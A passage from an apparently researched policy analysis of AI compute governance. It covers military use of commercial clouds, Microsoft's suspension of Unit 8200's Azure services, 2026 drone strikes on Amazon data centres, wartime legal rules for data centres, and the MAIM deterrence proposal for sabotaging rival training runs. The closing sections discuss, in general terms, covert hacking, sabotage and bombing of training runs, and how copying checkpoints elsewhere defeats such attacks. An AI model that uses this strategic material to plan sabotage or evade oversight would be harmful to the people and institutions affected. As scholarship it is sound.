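On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal, that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would measure this by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, though he offered to work with OpenAI on it.

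A limit on perplexity would account for better methods that get more out of the same chips, because it applies to the finished model. It would also let data centre operators keep most of their information confidential, since an auditor would need access to the model and not to the provider's records. But developers can measure perplexity only once training is under way, and an auditor can test only the models it knows about. To use this limit between rivals, governments would still need a way to find large undeclared training runs.

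## Military reliance on commercial clouds and attacks on data centres

Armed forces already use many of the data centres that inspectors would visit under these proposals. Militaries rent computing from the same companies that serve banks and hospitals, which gives the companies some power over military operations and can make their data centres targets. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

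### How armed forces rent

The Pentagon buys commercial cloud services mainly through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). In December 2022 it awarded JWCC contracts to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* puts their combined ceiling at $9 billion. The four companies compete for individual orders, which totalled nearly $1 billion by August 2024. The companies provide everything from unclassified office systems to top-secret networks and equipment that troops take into the field.

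An earlier Pentagon plan would have given all the work to one company. Microsoft won that contract in 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021. The Pentagon now has four providers, so no single company can cut it off completely, though moving a large military system to another cloud can take months.

American forces sometimes use machines that they do not share with civilians. Cloud providers must generally keep military data in the United States or on US military premises, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, and Amazon has built self-contained data centres that the Pentagon can move to remote places.

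Israel also depends heavily on commercial providers. In 2021 its government signed Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion, with Google and Amazon. RUSI notes that both companies have long-term contracts with the Israeli military. Israel argues that the companies offer advanced processors and storage that its state-owned data centres could not provide alone.

### When a provider withdraws its service

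On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* describes a system that collected millions of calls a day. The unit held up to 8,000 terabytes of data in a Dutch data centre, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. At the standard telephone rate of 64,000 bits a second, 8,000 terabytes can hold about 280 million hours of speech.

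Microsoft began a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the story, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled particular subscriptions for one unit of the ministry, including some storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

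Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from opening the ministry's files, including the recordings, so it examined its own accounts, internal documents and messages. Such records can show how much storage a customer uses, where that storage is and which services the customer has bought, but not what the files contain. Smith acknowledged that some of the *Guardian*'s sources had information that Microsoft could not get. A provider can thus enforce its terms against a military customer without reading its data, but it may need an outsider to tell it what to investigate.

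The cutoff probably inconvenienced Unit 8200 more than it weakened the unit. Ynetnews reports that the data left the Dutch site soon after the *Guardian*'s article and may have gone to Amazon. One company cannot stop a customer from switching to a competitor, so a lasting denial of cloud services would require the main providers to act together or a government to order it.

Some customers also negotiate protection against suspension. In October 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their usual terms of service. If the report is correct, the two companies best placed to follow Microsoft's example have agreed not to do so.

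Lawfare concluded that companies, as well as governments, can use "kill switches". Microsoft used its power to limit the surveillance of civilians, but a company could also cut off an army defending its country. Mantellassi and Persi Paoli cite Elon Musk's refusal to let Ukraine use his Starlink satellite network for an attack in Crimea. No treaty or court decided what the company should do in either case.

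Microsoft has since tried to make such decisions more systematic. In June 2026 it announced stricter human-rights checks on security customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to the Israeli news site Ynet (אדלסון 2026, *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*). The reporting channels may matter more than the checks, since employees who work with a military customer often know things that the company cannot learn from its billing records.

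### Attacks on data centres since 2022

Armies had attacked data centres before 2026. Microsoft reported that a Russian cruise missile hit a Ukrainian government data centre early in the 2022 invasion. A week before the invasion, Ukraine had changed its law to let the government store data in foreign clouds, and it moved a great deal of data abroad.

The attacks in the Gulf began the day after the United States and Israel opened their campaign against Iran. The evidence for them varies.

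| Date in 2026 | Place | Attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | United Arab Emirates | Drones hit two Amazon data centres | Amazon confirmed it |
| 1 March | Bahrain | A drone landed near an Amazon data centre and damaged it | Amazon confirmed the damage |
| 5 March | Tehran | American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres | Press reports |
| July | Bahrain | Cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's main site | Iranian claim |

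Fortune (2026) published Amazon's confirmation. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) and *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) report a bombing in Tehran, and TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports the Iranian claim.

The first attacks started fires and cut off power, and the water used to fight the fires did more damage. Banks, payment platforms and food-delivery apps stopped working for many customers. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports that government bodies also relied on the damaged sites.

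Amazon divides each region into "availability zones" so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. This works well against floods and accidental fires, which seldom affect two zones at once, but an attacker can target several. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the March strikes critically impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates. In April a second zone failed in Bahrain, and the whole region went offline.

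On 15 September Amazon said that it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of the Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers in both countries had moved by then, using backups where they had them. Keeping a second copy in another country protected data much better than keeping one nearby.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the March attacks and said the data centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. No public evidence confirms this. RUSI thinks the strikes suited Iran's broader aim of making the war costly for America's Gulf allies, and Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* suggests that the sites may have been targets of opportunity. Iranian news agencies later listed dozens of other facilities in the region that they considered suitable targets, including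 data centres of the big American technology companies.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre is a civilian object unless it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. These conditions come from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the conditions bind them as customary law.

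A data centre is a lawful target only if that particular building serves the military or is about to. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough. Suppose an army trained a targeting model in a data centre last year and its drones now carry the finished model. On Just Security's reading, the earlier training does not make the building a target today. If the army still uses the data centre every week to retrain the model on new battlefield images, the building probably is a target.

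An attacker in doubt about whether a building is civilian must presume that it is. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres", but the law requires an attacker to establish that role before striking. Opinio Juris considers the strikes likely war crimes. The arms-control researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Just Security and ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) consider the public record too limited to decide whether the strikes were lawful. Their caution is sensible because armies do not reveal where their software runs. But Iran had the duty to resolve the doubt before attacking, and it has published nothing that would do so.

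According to the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the dominant view is that if an army rents part of a data centre, the whole building can become a military objective (The Intercept, 2026). An attack is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, but states disagree about what counts as civilian harm.

If an army rented one of a data centre's 20 server rooms, the United States and Israel would treat the whole building as a single target. When weighing civilian harm, they would count harm to people inside and to neighbouring civilian buildings, but not the loss of the 19 civilian rooms. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count the civilian servers, and would also expect the attacker to use a less destructive method where feasible, such as hacking the army's servers.

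Both approaches count foreseeable physical harm beyond the data centre, such as harm to hospital patients whose treatment depends on the servers, but not inconvenience, such as a banking app that stops working. Lawyers have not settled whether data is an "object", so the permanent loss of customers' files in Bahrain might not count in itself. Attackers seldom know which services run in a given building, so much of the harm is hard to foresee.

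Backups also affect the calculation. If an army keeps copies of its data in several places, destroying one copy gives the attacker less advantage and so justifies less civilian harm.

### When the host country is neutral

An army at war might use a data centre in a neutral country. Hague Convention V of 1907 does not require a neutral country to stop either side from using its telegraph and telephone cables. CCDCOE's *Neutrality*, a guide from a cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes how governments apply this rule to computers. France and Austria accept that military data may pass through neutral networks. The Czech Republic holds that a neutral country may not let either side use computers on its territory for military purposes, with an exception for public networks such as the internet.

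Training a targeting model on 1,000 rented chips involves far more than relaying a message, so the exception for cables probably does not cover it. If China were at war and its army rented the Malaysian machines in the hypothetical case, a neutral Malaysia would have to stop the work once it knew about it. Austria would extend this duty to activities that the neutral country should have known about. If Malaysia did nothing, China's enemy might claim a right to attack the data centre, though the UN Charter's limits on force would still apply.

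Italy and the Netherlands add that a neutral country may not deny its computer systems to one side and leave them open to the other. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for Malaysian data centres to serve large Chinese customers than American ones. If Malaysia itself enforced that difference during a war between the United States and China, China could accuse it of taking sides.

UNIDIR warns that a state may feel compelled to attack data centres far from the fighting if its enemy depends on them, which would spread the war. The owners might not be compensated for the damage. Abuwasel cites a 1923 precedent, in which an arbitration tribunal rejected Britain's claim on behalf of a company whose telegraph cable the US Navy had cut at Manila in 1898.

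### UN norms and separate military clouds

Under the UN's voluntary 2015 norms, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure serving the public. They should also protect their own infrastructure and respond when other states ask for help. The norms cover only cyber operations, so they apply to a cyberattack that erases a cloud provider's disks but not to a drone strike that burns them. UNIDIR proposes discussing the protection of shared infrastructure in the Global Mechanism, a new UN forum on digital security.

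The ICRC is developing a digital emblem that would let hospitals and aid organisations mark their computers as protected, much as a red cross on the roof marks a hospital. A prototype deployment was announced in July 2026. Hickey and colleagues note that the emblem may not solve the problem of machines that serve both civilians and an army.

Another model is the 1988 agreement in which India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these sites every January. States could make a similar agreement for data centres that serve hospitals and banks. They would need some way to show that no army used the listed buildings, which again raises the question of inspection.

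Many lawyers would prefer armed forces to keep out of civilian data centres. States at war must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that mixing military and civilian work may itself raise legal concerns. SMEX, a Lebanese digital-rights group, thinks data centres should not be lawful targets, but wants governments and operators to take precautions to prevent them from becoming lawful targets. Just Security suggests that armed forces that cannot avoid commercial providers should use separate buildings, or at least stay out of those that hold health and banking data.

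South Korea built a separate defence data centre. This separation protected civilian services when North Korean hackers broke into the centre, but the hackers reportedly stole war plans.

Reserving machines for military use is also expensive, because an army has to pay for capacity it needs only in a crisis. For example, at $3.50 an hour per chip, an army that normally needs 1,000 H100s but needs 10,000 for one month of the year would pay about $54 million a year to rent only what it uses, and about $307 million to reserve all 10,000 permanently. Hickey and colleagues add that many companies cannot yet separate military from civilian work, particularly when a government buys an ordinary commercial product.

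One objection to separate military data centres is that they would be less resilient, because a known military site is an easy target, whereas a large commercial cloud can move work among many sites. Ukraine protected its government data by spreading it across foreign clouds. An army could get some of the same protection by using several data centres of its own, at greater cost. It might still prefer to share data centres with civilians in the hope that an enemy would hesitate to attack, but sharing puts those civilians at risk. The best compromise is probably to move the systems that support live operations to military data centres and leave payroll and email on the commercial cloud.

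Separation would also have a drawback for arms control. Microsoft could disable Unit 8200's services because it ran the machines, but no outside provider could do that to an army that runs its own cloud.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists think the vulnerability of data centres could help keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state which built superintelligence first could overpower its rivals or lose control of the system. Its rivals would find either outcome intolerable and would sabotage the project to prevent it. Because sabotage is relatively easy, each state would expect its own bid for dominance to fail and would hold back.

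Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. A state could begin by spying, then hack a training run to covertly sabotage it, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb the data centre. To keep the arrangement stable, they want governments to explain these steps to one another and to build the largest data centres far from cities.

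For the threat to work, a state has to know when to carry it out. Satellites cannot show which training run inside a data centre would give a rival a decisive lead. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A better training method could put a rival ahead without any change to its buildings, and a misread sign could provoke an attack on a harmless project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect spies and hackers to supply the missing information. They may well do so for a project with thousands of employees, but much less reliably for a small team that keeps a better method secret.

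An attacker that claimed responsibility for sabotaging a data centre would make its threat credible, but the victim would know whom to punish. The Stuxnet worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 while showing their operators normal readings, and no government has officially admitted responsibility. Similar sabotage would be hard to notice in a very large computing cluster, where hardware fails many times a day anyway. A developer that mistook it for ordinary hardware failure would lose time but would not be deterred. A private warning between governments might deter the developer without provoking retaliation, provided that it stayed private.

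An AI model can survive the bombing of the data centre where it is being trained if a copy exists elsewhere. Developers regularly save the state of a training run. For a model with a trillion parameters, the saved state takes up about 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line could copy to another site in under 20 minutes. The developer could then resume training wherever it had enough chips. If it had lost half its training compute, the simple calculation used earlier for denied rentals gives a delay of about four months.

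Supporters can reply that four months may be enough to force negotiations, and that the attacker could strike again. Spreading the chips over ten known sites would not help the developer much, because if only one survived, a 30-day run would take 300 days. Hidden sites are a more serious problem for the attacker. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger nuclear weapons programme in secret. Cloud computing also lets a developer train abroad, so an American attack on the machines a Chinese developer uses in Johor would be an attack on Malaysia.

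The Gulf conflict is weak evidence of whether attacks on data centres cause escalation, because the war had already started when Iran bombed data centres, and the reported strikes on Tehran's data centres came four days later. A peacetime attack on Chinese or American soil would be much more dangerous, since both countries have nuclear weapons. It would also be very hard to justify legally, because the right of self-defence depends on an armed attack, and training a model does not count as an armed attack.

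The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading in one respect, because a state that can retaliate after a nuclear attack can wait, while a state under MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds. The fear of being too late pushes it to act on poor evidence. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned whether MAIM would be stable. Defenders can answer that an unrestrained race would be unstable too, and that most sabotage would stop well short of missiles. This is a fairly good defence of a hack that delays a training run by a few weeks, but a poor defence of an air strike.

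MAIM also conflicts with a norm against attacking data centres, because it works only if the largest ones remain exposed to attack, and the norm would put many of them off limits. Governments could reduce this conflict by building training centres away from the machines that serve the public. But a state that expected sabotage would have a strong incentive to put its most valuable chips in the same building as servers that hold hospital records.
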